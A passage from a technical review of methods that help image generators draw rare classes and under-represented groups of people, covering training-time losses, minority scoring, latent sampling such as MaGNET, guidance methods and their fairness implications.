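The full objective adds both losses to the ordinary one, each weighted by 0.05 in the main experiments. The factor $t/T$ concentrates the alignment on the noisiest steps, where images of different classes look similar. Rare classes can therefore share layouts with common ones, as in Class-Balancing Diffusion Models.

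The method runs on both U-Nets and transformers. On ImageNet-LT, it lowered a transformer's FID from 19.9 to 15.1 overall and from 33.9 to 22.5 for the rarest classes, although recall fell from 18.6 to 17.3 per cent. These runs also used resampling, which on its own brought the overall FID down to 16.7. Two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the older technique. TinyImageNet shows the same for the rarest classes:

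| Training method | FID, all classes | FID, rarest classes |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 18.7 | 40.1 |
| Resampling only | 17.2 | 33.6 |
| The two new losses only | 17.2 | 37.9 |
| Both | 15.2 | 30.4 |
| Uncorrected, trained on the complete dataset | 15.7 | 25.6 |

Combining resampling with the new losses works better than using either alone, so the losses probably offset some of the harm that repetition does. For the rarest classes, the combination closed about two thirds of the gap to a model trained on the complete TinyImageNet. Chen and colleagues did not resample on CIFAR10-LT or CIFAR100-LT, where the new losses closed only 37 and 13 per cent of the corresponding gaps. The new losses also make training about 1.3 times slower.

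None of these papers compares this method directly with CORAL. On CIFAR100-LT, it lowered the FID from 7.09 to 5.99, a smaller improvement than CORAL's, but the starting points and training settings differed. CORAL's higher recall counts against Chen and colleagues' argument that pulling images of a class together cannot help diversity, at least when the pull is applied to a projection of the features.

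### Use on groups of people

These benchmarks consist mostly of animals, vehicles, household objects and places. The classes of CelebA-5 are black, brown, blond and grey hair, and baldness. Rodriguez and colleagues kept only portraits with exactly one of these labels. Hair colour is related to age and ethnicity, but the results don't show how well any model generated older people or any ethnic group.

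CIFAR-100 has five demographic classes: baby, boy, girl, man and woman. The long-tailed version reduces the number of pictures per class in alphabetical order, so by the standard formula it has 58 pictures of men and five of women, and 299 of boys and 98 of girls. None of the papers discusses this severe but accidental gender imbalance, and at 32 by 32 pixels the faces are too small for a useful comparison.

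Common classes mostly kept their quality under these corrections. CORAL improved nearly every class of CIFAR10-LT, and conditional–unconditional alignment left the FID of the most common TinyImageNet classes at 21.3. The exception was Class-Balancing Diffusion Models, which made common classes worse in Chen and colleagues' tests. A developer might therefore be able to correct a face generator without making the majority's images worse, though this needs testing on faces.

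The need for labels is a larger obstacle. All the diffusion methods use class labels in their tests, and most work by comparing labels. If the labels are occupations, the penalties compare doctors with lawyers but not female doctors with male doctors, so they do nothing specific for women. Labelling millions of photographs by race or disability would introduce errors and require sensitive judgements about the people in them. The two losses of conditional–unconditional alignment need only the usual conditioning input, which could be a caption, but the resampling that produced much of the improvement requires information about which groups are rare.

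*PoGDiff* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes text-to-image models on uneven collections of captioned images and replaces the usual training target with a product of normal distributions. This setting is closer to the systems people use than any ten-class benchmark.

Correcting existing models also matters, because few developers can afford to retrain a large one. Zhang and colleagues applied oriented calibration to models that had already been trained normally. Correcting a model after 400,000 steps lowered its FID from 10.20 to 8.12, compared with 6.89 for a model corrected from the start. Correcting it late therefore achieved just over 60 per cent of the improvement gained by correcting from the start.

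Another approach changes how much of the network each class can use. *Improving Diffusion Models for Class-imbalanced Training Data via Capacity Manipulation* reports that common classes take up more of a model's capacity than they need. Its method reserves some capacity for rare classes. Developers can combine this method with the earlier corrections.

Sharing layouts across classes could backfire for groups that differ from the majority in more than details. A missing arm changes the outline of the body, which forms while the image is still noisy, so a method that makes predictions more alike at that stage might give an amputee both arms. CORAL avoids this problem, but only if the training data labels amputees.

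### Separating groups and stereotypes

Pushing groups apart in feature space could make stereotypes worse. A contrastive loss rewards any feature that helps distinguish the labels, whether or not it defines the group. In CelebA-5, most people with grey hair are presumably older. The features of a young person with grey hair may lie close to those of young people with brown hair, but CORAL's loss pulls them towards the other grey-haired portraits. The model might then learn to generate everyone with grey hair as old. If the labels were "man" and "woman", clothing and hairstyles could also become less varied within each group. Under racial labels, people of mixed ancestry might be harmed most, because the loss pushes their images towards one group and away from the other.

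CORAL's results give some reason to doubt this. Recall on CelebA-5 rose from 0.52 to 0.59, so the portraits as a whole became more varied. CORAL's generated tulips still had colours from other flowers, so separation does not block all sharing. CORAL also worked best at lower guidance scales than Class-Balancing Diffusion Models did, and strong guidance itself makes images more uniform.

But recall pools all five classes, so a gain among brown-haired people could hide a loss among grey-haired ones. A better test would be to train the same model with and without CORAL, generate equal numbers of portraits for each group, and count the traits that the labels don't mention, such as age, dress and setting. If young people made up a smaller fraction of the grey-haired portraits with CORAL than without it or in real photographs, separation would have strengthened the stereotype.

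## Finding and sampling sparse regions without retraining

Correcting a generator during training requires access to its training process and, for most methods, labels. Someone who downloads a finished model may have neither, so several methods leave the model's weights unchanged. Some find rare images or the codes that produce them, and others change how the program picks codes or removes noise. Most of their tests measure how often rare images appear, which is a poor measure of the quality of those images.

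### The minority score

Um, Lee and Ye (2023), in *Don't Play Favorites*, find unusual images by checking how well they survive noise. Their program adds heavy noise to a real image $x_0$ and lets a trained diffusion model guess the original from the noisy version $x_t$ in a single step. The guess $\hat x_0$ is the picture that would give $x_t$ if the model's noise prediction were exactly right:

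$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

The minority score is the distance $d$ between the original and the guess, averaged over random noise:

$$\ell(x_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[d(x_0,\hat x_0)\big].$$

The model restores common images more accurately because its best guess is an average of all the clean pictures that could have led to the noisy one, weighted by their probability. Suppose a feature is 0 in group A and 1 in group B, and group B supplies 4 per cent of the training images. Once the noise hides which group a picture shows, the model guesses about 0.04 for every picture. The squared error is about 0.0016 for group A and 0.92 for group B. With celebrity portraits, the model restored the pose and apparent gender in common pictures but replaced the unusual features of rare ones with common features.

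The amount of noise matters because nearly every image can be recovered from a little noise, while even common ones are lost under almost total noise. When Um and colleagues added noise up to step 900 of 1,000 to celebrity faces, the score agreed well with an image's average distance to its nearest neighbours. Portraits with hats or spectacles scored high, as did brain scans with shrunken tissue. One random draw of noise per image was enough to compute the score.

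The choice of distance measure affects how the score varies with brightness. With squared pixel differences, the 1,000 highest-scoring faces had an average brightness of 119, compared with 69 for the 1,000 lowest-scoring. Um and colleagues therefore used LPIPS, a network-based distance designed to match human judgements of similarity, which they describe as insensitive to brightness. But with LPIPS the averages were 103 and 131, a smaller difference in the opposite direction. Anyone who uses the score on portraits should check whether dark skin, or just dim lighting, raises it.

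A high score shows that an image is rare, but not that the model draws such images badly. With squared distances, the score is proportional to the model's error in predicting the noise. Even a perfect model makes large errors on rare images at this stage, because the noise has hidden what made them rare. A rare photograph might also get a low score, and so look common, if the model has memorised it and restores it well. The score also picks out oddities unrelated to demographic groups, so people still have to identify who or what is in the high-scoring images.

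### How a generator stretches its codes

The minority score needs real images to test. Another approach examines the generator itself, by measuring how much the picture changes when the code changes slightly. Humayun, Amara and colleagues (2025), in *What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold?*, treat the generator near any code as a linear map. Its singular values $\sigma_i$ show how much it stretches a small change along each of its main directions. Two summaries of these values are

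$$\psi = \sum_i \log \sigma_i, \qquad \nu = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \alpha_i\log\alpha_i\Big), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

Local scaling measures the generator's total stretching near a latent code. Local rank is the effective number of directions in which the picture can change. If a generator stretches one direction by 3 and leaves another unchanged, it multiplies areas by 3 and has a local rank of about 1.75. If it stretches both by 2, it multiplies areas by 4 and has a local rank of 2. Local complexity estimates how many separate linear pieces make up the generator's map near the code.

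If latent codes are evenly spread, a generator that stretches one region ten times as much as another spreads its images ten times as thinly there. The density of its output is then proportional to $e^{-\psi}$, so images from strongly stretched regions are rare.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022), the measurements cover the decoder, which turns a compressed image code into pixels. The diffusion process that supplies these codes does not spread them evenly, so the decoder's stretching accounts for only part of an image's rarity. It also cannot show whether a prompt leads to the right latent region.

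The measures tracked visible properties of the images. When Humayun and colleagues encoded 20,000 ImageNet photographs, those with low local scaling mostly showed a single subject with little background, while those with high scaling were more complex. When they grouped real and generated images by local scaling, diversity rose from the lowest bins to the middle ones and then fell. For generated images, a network's prediction of human preference rose slightly and then dropped in the highest bins, especially at low guidance scales. Codes on the way to memorised images had lower scaling than codes for ordinary captions.

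Low local scaling can indicate a common subject or a copied photograph, but blurring a picture also lowers it. On a flat slice through the codes for a cat, a dog and a fox, the decoder produced broken images far outside the triangle between the three codes, yet scaling was lower there than inside the triangle. High scaling is also ambiguous, because adding random noise to a picture raises it. A developer could not use local scaling alone to decide which group a model draws badly, but it might help in choosing codes for people to inspect.

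Local scaling can also steer generation. Humayun and colleagues trained a second network to predict local scaling and used that network's gradient during denoising. In a test on 2,560 pictures of dogs, higher scaling added texture, contrast and background detail, and for most bins it raised diversity and predicted preference. But the added detail may not be accurate, and a sharper portrait can still have the wrong nose or an extra arm.

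Measuring local scaling and rank is slow. It took 3,929 seconds for 1,000 codes, or about four seconds each. At that rate, measuring the steering network's smallest training set, with 50,000 images, would take about 55 hours, and the largest, with 800,000, would take 36 days.

### Even sampling with MaGNET

*MaGNET* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022) uses stretching to change which pictures an already trained GAN or VAE produces. It draws many input codes evenly from the latent space (250,000 for StyleGAN2) and computes how much the generator stretches the space around each one. It then picks codes from this pool with probability proportional to the stretching. Pictures from thinly covered regions therefore come up more often, and the output is spread evenly over everything the generator can produce.

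MaGNET samples evenly across the range of images a generator can produce, so it gives groups equal shares only if the generator's images of them are equally varied. Suppose that group B takes up 4 per cent of the code space and group A the rest, but that their faces vary equally. The generator must then stretch group B's codes 24 times as much as group A's, so MaGNET picks each of them 24 times as often and each group gets a share of 50 per cent. If the generator has learned only half of group B's variety, group B's share falls to one third. The method therefore helps a group less when training has failed to capture its variety.

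Applying MaGNET to the mapping that produces StyleGAN2's intermediate latent space W changed the split between women and men from 67–33 to 60–40. The paper reports this as a 41 per cent reduction in gender bias because the distance from an even split fell from 17 points to 10. It also reports that precision and recall improved, one by about 3 per cent and the other by about 4, but the abstract and the main text differ on which is which.

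Humayun and colleagues tested MaGNET on a VAE trained on coloured pictures of the digit 8, most of them close to cyan. MaGNET made the colours in the output roughly equally common, except around red, where the training set had few examples. They explain that the VAE had learned this region incorrectly and that uniform sampling could not recover it.

The same limit applies to any method that only chooses latent codes. A GAN or VAE decoder with fixed weights can produce only a fixed set of images, $\{G(z)\}$, and the choice of codes changes only how often each image appears. If the generator gives every member of group B the wrong hair texture, using MaGNET to sample group B more often also produces the wrong texture more often.

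Uniform sampling can still be useful for finding faults. On a GAN trained on celebrity portraits, MaGNET produced more young people, hats and bald heads, but also more pictures that were not recognisable as celebrity faces. Ordinary sampling had mostly hidden these failures. Some of them may come from the gaps between kinds of image. A GAN learns to give these gaps almost no probability, but uniform sampling draws pictures from them again.

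A later method, *Polarity Sampling* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022), lets the user choose between common and rare images by raising the stretching to an adjustable power. According to *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024), strongly negative powers produce typical, high-quality pictures, and strongly positive ones produce rarer and more varied pictures. Negative powers resemble truncation, while positive powers can expose whatever the generator learned badly. The same overview notes that MaGNET assumes the network has learned the real data well enough, and suggests using the method to test that assumption.

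### Guiding a diffusion model towards rare images

MaGNET has to collect a pool of codes first. A diffusion model can instead change course while it removes the noise. In minority guidance, Um and colleagues use the minority score to steer it in four steps:

1. Compute the minority score of each available training image.
2. Sort the images into equally large classes by score, such as 100 classes for celebrity faces.
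3. Train a classifier to recognise these classes in noisy images.
4. During generation, choose a class $c$ and add the classifier's gradient to the diffusion score.

With $w$ for the strength of the guidance, the new score is

$$\hat s_t(x) = s_t(x) + w\,\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x).$$

Choosing a high class produces unusual pictures, while a low class produces typical ones. No step requires knowing which people or objects are rare.

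Um and colleagues compared the results with the most isolated real images in each collection, such as the 10,000 most isolated celebrity portraits. The arrows run from ordinary sampling to minority guidance:

| Images | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 75.1 → 27.0 | 0.97 → 0.89 | 0.23 → 0.34 |
| Bedrooms | 62.8 → 41.5 | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.16 → 0.10 |
| ImageNet photographs | 17.4 → 13.8 | 0.87 → 0.85 | 0.35 → 0.45 |
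| Brain MRI | 21.7 → 19.7 | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.37 → 0.47 |

The large fall in FID for faces mainly reflects an increase in unusual faces. The reference set contains only rare portraits, so even a generator that made flawless images would get a poor FID if most of them were common portraits. Producing more rare portraits would lower its FID without improving image quality. Precision is also hard to interpret, because isolated photographs have large spheres around them, and poor images can fall inside.

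A fairer test of quality would compare the same kind of rare picture with and without guidance, for example 1,000 portraits of bald men from each sampler. The study includes a sampler steered by labels for baldness, glasses, moustaches and hats, but scores it against the same reference set of isolated portraits. That sampler had an FID of 51.7, much worse than minority guidance. Part of the difference comes from the choice of reference set, because a portrait can be isolated for reasons that these four labels do not cover.

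The brain scans come closest to a practical use. Of the 13,640 training slices, 600 came from people with probable dementia. Higher minority classes produced pictures with more severe tissue loss. The evidence is sample pictures and feature scores, which cannot show that the tissue loss is anatomically correct. Experts often found the signs of dementia clearer in real scans than in those FairGen generated, which is another reason for caution.

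Minority guidance takes little extra computation once the diffusion model is trained. For CIFAR-10, sorting the images took 3 minutes and training the classifier took 20 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Generating an image took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.12. The method needs training images, but with only a fifth of CIFAR-10 it still produced more rare images, although recall fell from 0.63 to 0.56. Um and colleagues warn that someone could use low classes to suppress minorities.

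Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, avoid training a new classifier. They start with a diffusion model that accepts class labels and an existing classifier for those labels. Ordinary classifier guidance moves a picture towards what the classifier recognises most confidently, which favours typical examples. Their method reverses that push on the noisy image $x_t$ and adds an opposite one, computed on the model's current guess of the finished picture, $\hat x_0$. If $\mu$ is the average of the model's next, slightly cleaner image, the new average is

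$$\tilde\mu = \mu - a\,\Sigma\,n\big(\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)\big) + b\,\Sigma\,n\big(\nabla_{\hat x_0}\log p(y\mid \hat x_0)\big),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the variance of the step, $n$ normalises the gradients, and $a$ and $b$ set the strength of each push. The first push leads away from typical members of the class. The second is meant to keep the picture realistic and within the class.

On ImageNet images 64 pixels wide, the new method's two reported settings raised recall, which measures coverage, from 0.63 to 0.65 and 0.67, but worsened FID from 2.1 to 3.0 and 4.2. An earlier method by Vikash Sehwag and colleagues, which trains an extra network to distinguish real images from generated ones, had a slightly higher recall of 0.68 but a worse FID of 5.7.

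The rise in FID does not prove that the pictures became worse, because this reference set contains typical images in their usual proportions, and any method that deliberately produces unusual ones will tend to score worse. Rare images may not have become better, despite the higher recall, and at 256 pixels Singh and colleagues show only a few examples from three classes (a fish, a butterfly and an electric guitar). They chose the two strengths by experimenting on one class, and other classes may need different settings.

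For images of people, moving away from a classifier's confident examples could have mixed results. If the classifier is most confident about male doctors in white coats, the first push could lead to a woman in a white coat, a man without one, or a picture that barely shows a doctor. The method cannot distinguish between these outcomes. It requires no training, but every denoising step needs two extra gradients from the classifier.

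### Choosing the starting noise with SeedSelect

SeedSelect looks for a better starting point instead of changing the path from noise to image, as guidance does. In *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) began by measuring how often Stable Diffusion generated the right object for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A classifier recognised the object in 52 per cent of the images for the 256 classes with fewer than 10,000 mentions in the training captions, compared with 97 per cent for classes with more than a million mentions.

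Thousands of photographs should be enough for a model to learn what a pay phone looks like. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the model has learned many such rare objects but can draw them only from a small part of the space of starting noises. A common object such as a dog appears in training with so many different noises that almost any starting noise works. For a rare object, most starting noises are unlike those the model was trained on with that prompt.

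SeedSelect looks for a suitable noise with the help of a few real photographs:

1. Generate a picture from the prompt and a random starting noise.
2. Compare its CLIP features with the average CLIP features of the photographs.
3. Compare its compressed image code with the codes of the photographs.
4. Adjust the starting noise to reduce both differences, and repeat until they stop shrinking.

The first comparison gets 90 per cent of the weight and the second 10 per cent. The table shows how often independent classifiers recognised the intended object or species in pictures of rare classes. The middle column is for a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on the real photographs.

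| Rare classes | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Fine-tuned | SeedSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 256 classes | 52.2% | 61.4% | 76.1% |
| CUB, 178 kinds of bird | 52.0% | 60.9% | 80.9% |
| iNaturalist, 7,070 species | 26.9% | 34.1% | 68.8% |

Human raters agreed with the classifiers, choosing SeedSelect's picture as the better match for rare ImageNet classes in 69 per cent of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 16 per cent, and rejecting both in the rest. These gains are in drawing the requested subject, which matters more to a user than how often that subject appears in unprompted output. They are weaker evidence of realism, since a somewhat distorted bird can still be recognisable.

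The best evidence that a different starting noise can also improve how well the model draws comes from images of hands. For prompts such as "shaking hands" and "a fist", people judged SeedSelect's picture more realistic than ordinary Stable Diffusion's in 62 per cent of cases, and the ordinary one more realistic in 16 per cent. Hands are common in photographs, so training had presumably captured more about them than the model's usual pictures showed.

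Part of the improvement may come from the reference photographs rather than from hidden knowledge in the model. The starting noise contains thousands of numbers, enough to encode details of the photographs. Samuel and colleagues kept the CLIP comparison fixed and varied how many photographs they used for the comparison of image codes. FID improved from 7.8 with none to 6.5 with five and 5.8 with 100, which suggests that the photographs supply some information about appearance. But they could not fully replace training, since generated images remained poor for concepts with only a few examples in the training data.

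On ImageNet as a whole, SeedSelect's FID was 6.5, against 6.4 for the unmodified model, and recall, which measures variety, fell slightly from 0.20 to 0.18. The loss of variety could be larger for pictures of a group of people, because the CLIP comparison pulls every picture towards the average of the photographs, which might be a middle-aged person facing the camera. Using a different small set of photographs for each picture would reduce this risk.

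Finding a noise takes one to four minutes per picture on an A100. A faster version takes one to five minutes for a new concept, then one or two seconds per picture. The noise it finds works only for the prompt used in the search. A user such as Jess Smith could in principle supply photographs of herself and have the program search for a noise that leaves her arm as it is. This would work only if CLIP's features or the image codes represented the missing forearm strongly enough, and nobody appears to have tested it.

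### Quality-diversity search

While SeedSelect targets one concept at a time, a quality-diversity search looks for good examples of many combinations of traits. Chang, Fontaine and colleagues (2024) applied this search to StyleGAN2 in *Quality-Diversity Generative Sampling for Learning with Synthetic Data*. Random samples from the generator contained about seven light-skinned faces for every dark-skinned one.

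The search fills a grid whose axes are traits such as skin tone and age. CLIP places each face on the grid by comparing it with text descriptions, and also scores how well the face fits a general description of a good portrait. The program changes the latent codes of faces it has already found to generate new ones, and keeps a new face if its cell is empty or it scores better than the face already there. Sampling evenly from the filled cells then gives a balanced set.

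Random sampling could also balance skin tones if surplus light-skinned faces were discarded. Collecting 1,000 dark-skinned faces would take about 8,000 samples. Combinations of traits require many more. If one face in 20 shows an old person, independently of skin tone, collecting 1,000 faces of old people with dark skin would take about 160,000 samples. A directed search can find such combinations while discarding fewer faces, but it must still generate and score many of them, and repeat the search for each new choice of traits.

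Classifiers trained on the balanced faces gave fairer results on face-recognition benchmarks while keeping their accuracy. The faces of rarer groups were therefore good enough to be useful for training, though this does not show that they were as realistic as the other faces.

The search selects better pictures but doesn't change the generator. It keeps the best face it finds in each cell, which should remove many obvious failures. However, Maluleke and colleagues found that generators trained on fewer faces of a race mainly lacked outstanding faces of that race, which the search depends on. CLIP may also be unreliable for judging faces, since Jung and colleagues found that its features often group poorly generated people with the wrong gender.

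### Methods that only balance shares

Distribution Guidance, which Parihar, Bhat and colleagues introduced in *Balancing Act* (2024), is designed to change only how often each group appears. A small network reads the bottleneck features of the diffusion model's U-Net and predicts the mix of groups in a whole batch of unfinished images. If the developer wants equal numbers of men and women but the network predicts 80 per cent men, the program adjusts the features at each denoising step to bring the predicted mix closer to the target. The diffusion model needs no retraining, but the small network must be trained on images that an existing classifier has labelled by group.

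This objective does not reward better pictures of women. StayFair, which keeps shares steady when the guidance scale changes, has the same limitation. Balancing the shares can also make poor image quality more visible. Suppose that 5 per cent of a generator's pictures of group A and 30 per cent of its pictures of group B are malformed, and that group B makes up 4 per cent of all pictures and group A the rest. Among 1,000 pictures, 48 of group A and 12 of group B are malformed. With equal shares and unchanged quality, the numbers are 25 and 150, so the total rises from 60 to 175.

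Changing the demographic group shown in an image during denoising can also damage the image. Rosenberg and colleagues found that ratings fell for every group after they edited age and other attributes this way. Evaluations of methods that balance group shares should therefore include each group's image quality before and after the correction.

These methods are still useful when the only problem is that a group appears too rarely. If a model draws female doctors well but seldom produces them, Distribution Guidance can make them appear more often without users having to change their prompts.

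### DQA-Guidance and the quality gap

Jung and colleagues developed the DQA score for differences in measured quality between groups, along with DQA-Guidance, which aims to reduce the quality gap directly. DQA-Guidance steers the denoising steps so that the distance between each group's generated images and its real photographs, measured in an image encoder's features, is more similar across groups.

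| Measure (lower is better) | Without guidance | With DQA-Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in feature distance between groups | 12.57 | 9.12 |
| Average feature distance | 109.93 | 96.38 |
| FID | 137.19 | 138.97 |

The gap fell by 27 per cent and the average distance by 12 per cent. The fall in the average suggests that the method did not narrow the gap by making the better-drawn group worse. If the figures describe two equally weighted groups, their distances from their reference sets fell from about 104 and 116 to about 92 and 101, and the group that started further away improved more.

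FID did not confirm the improvement and rose by about 1 per cent. The guidance may improve the features it uses to measure distance, while FID also responds to others. A change of 1.8 points at such a high FID could equally be noise. Human ratings of the images, scored separately for each group, would show whether the smaller distances correspond to better image quality. The chest X-ray test can't show this because its differences were within the error.

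Unlike MaGNET, DQA-Guidance can use information from outside the generator, because it compares the images with real photographs of each group. It may therefore correct features that the generator tends to get wrong, but the result depends on those photographs and on the encoder. If the reference photographs of group B are blurry, the guidance could blur group B's pictures even as its own measure improves. If the encoder does not detect that a forearm is missing, the guidance will not act to preserve the forearm. The method does not require retraining the model, but the reference photographs must be labelled by group.
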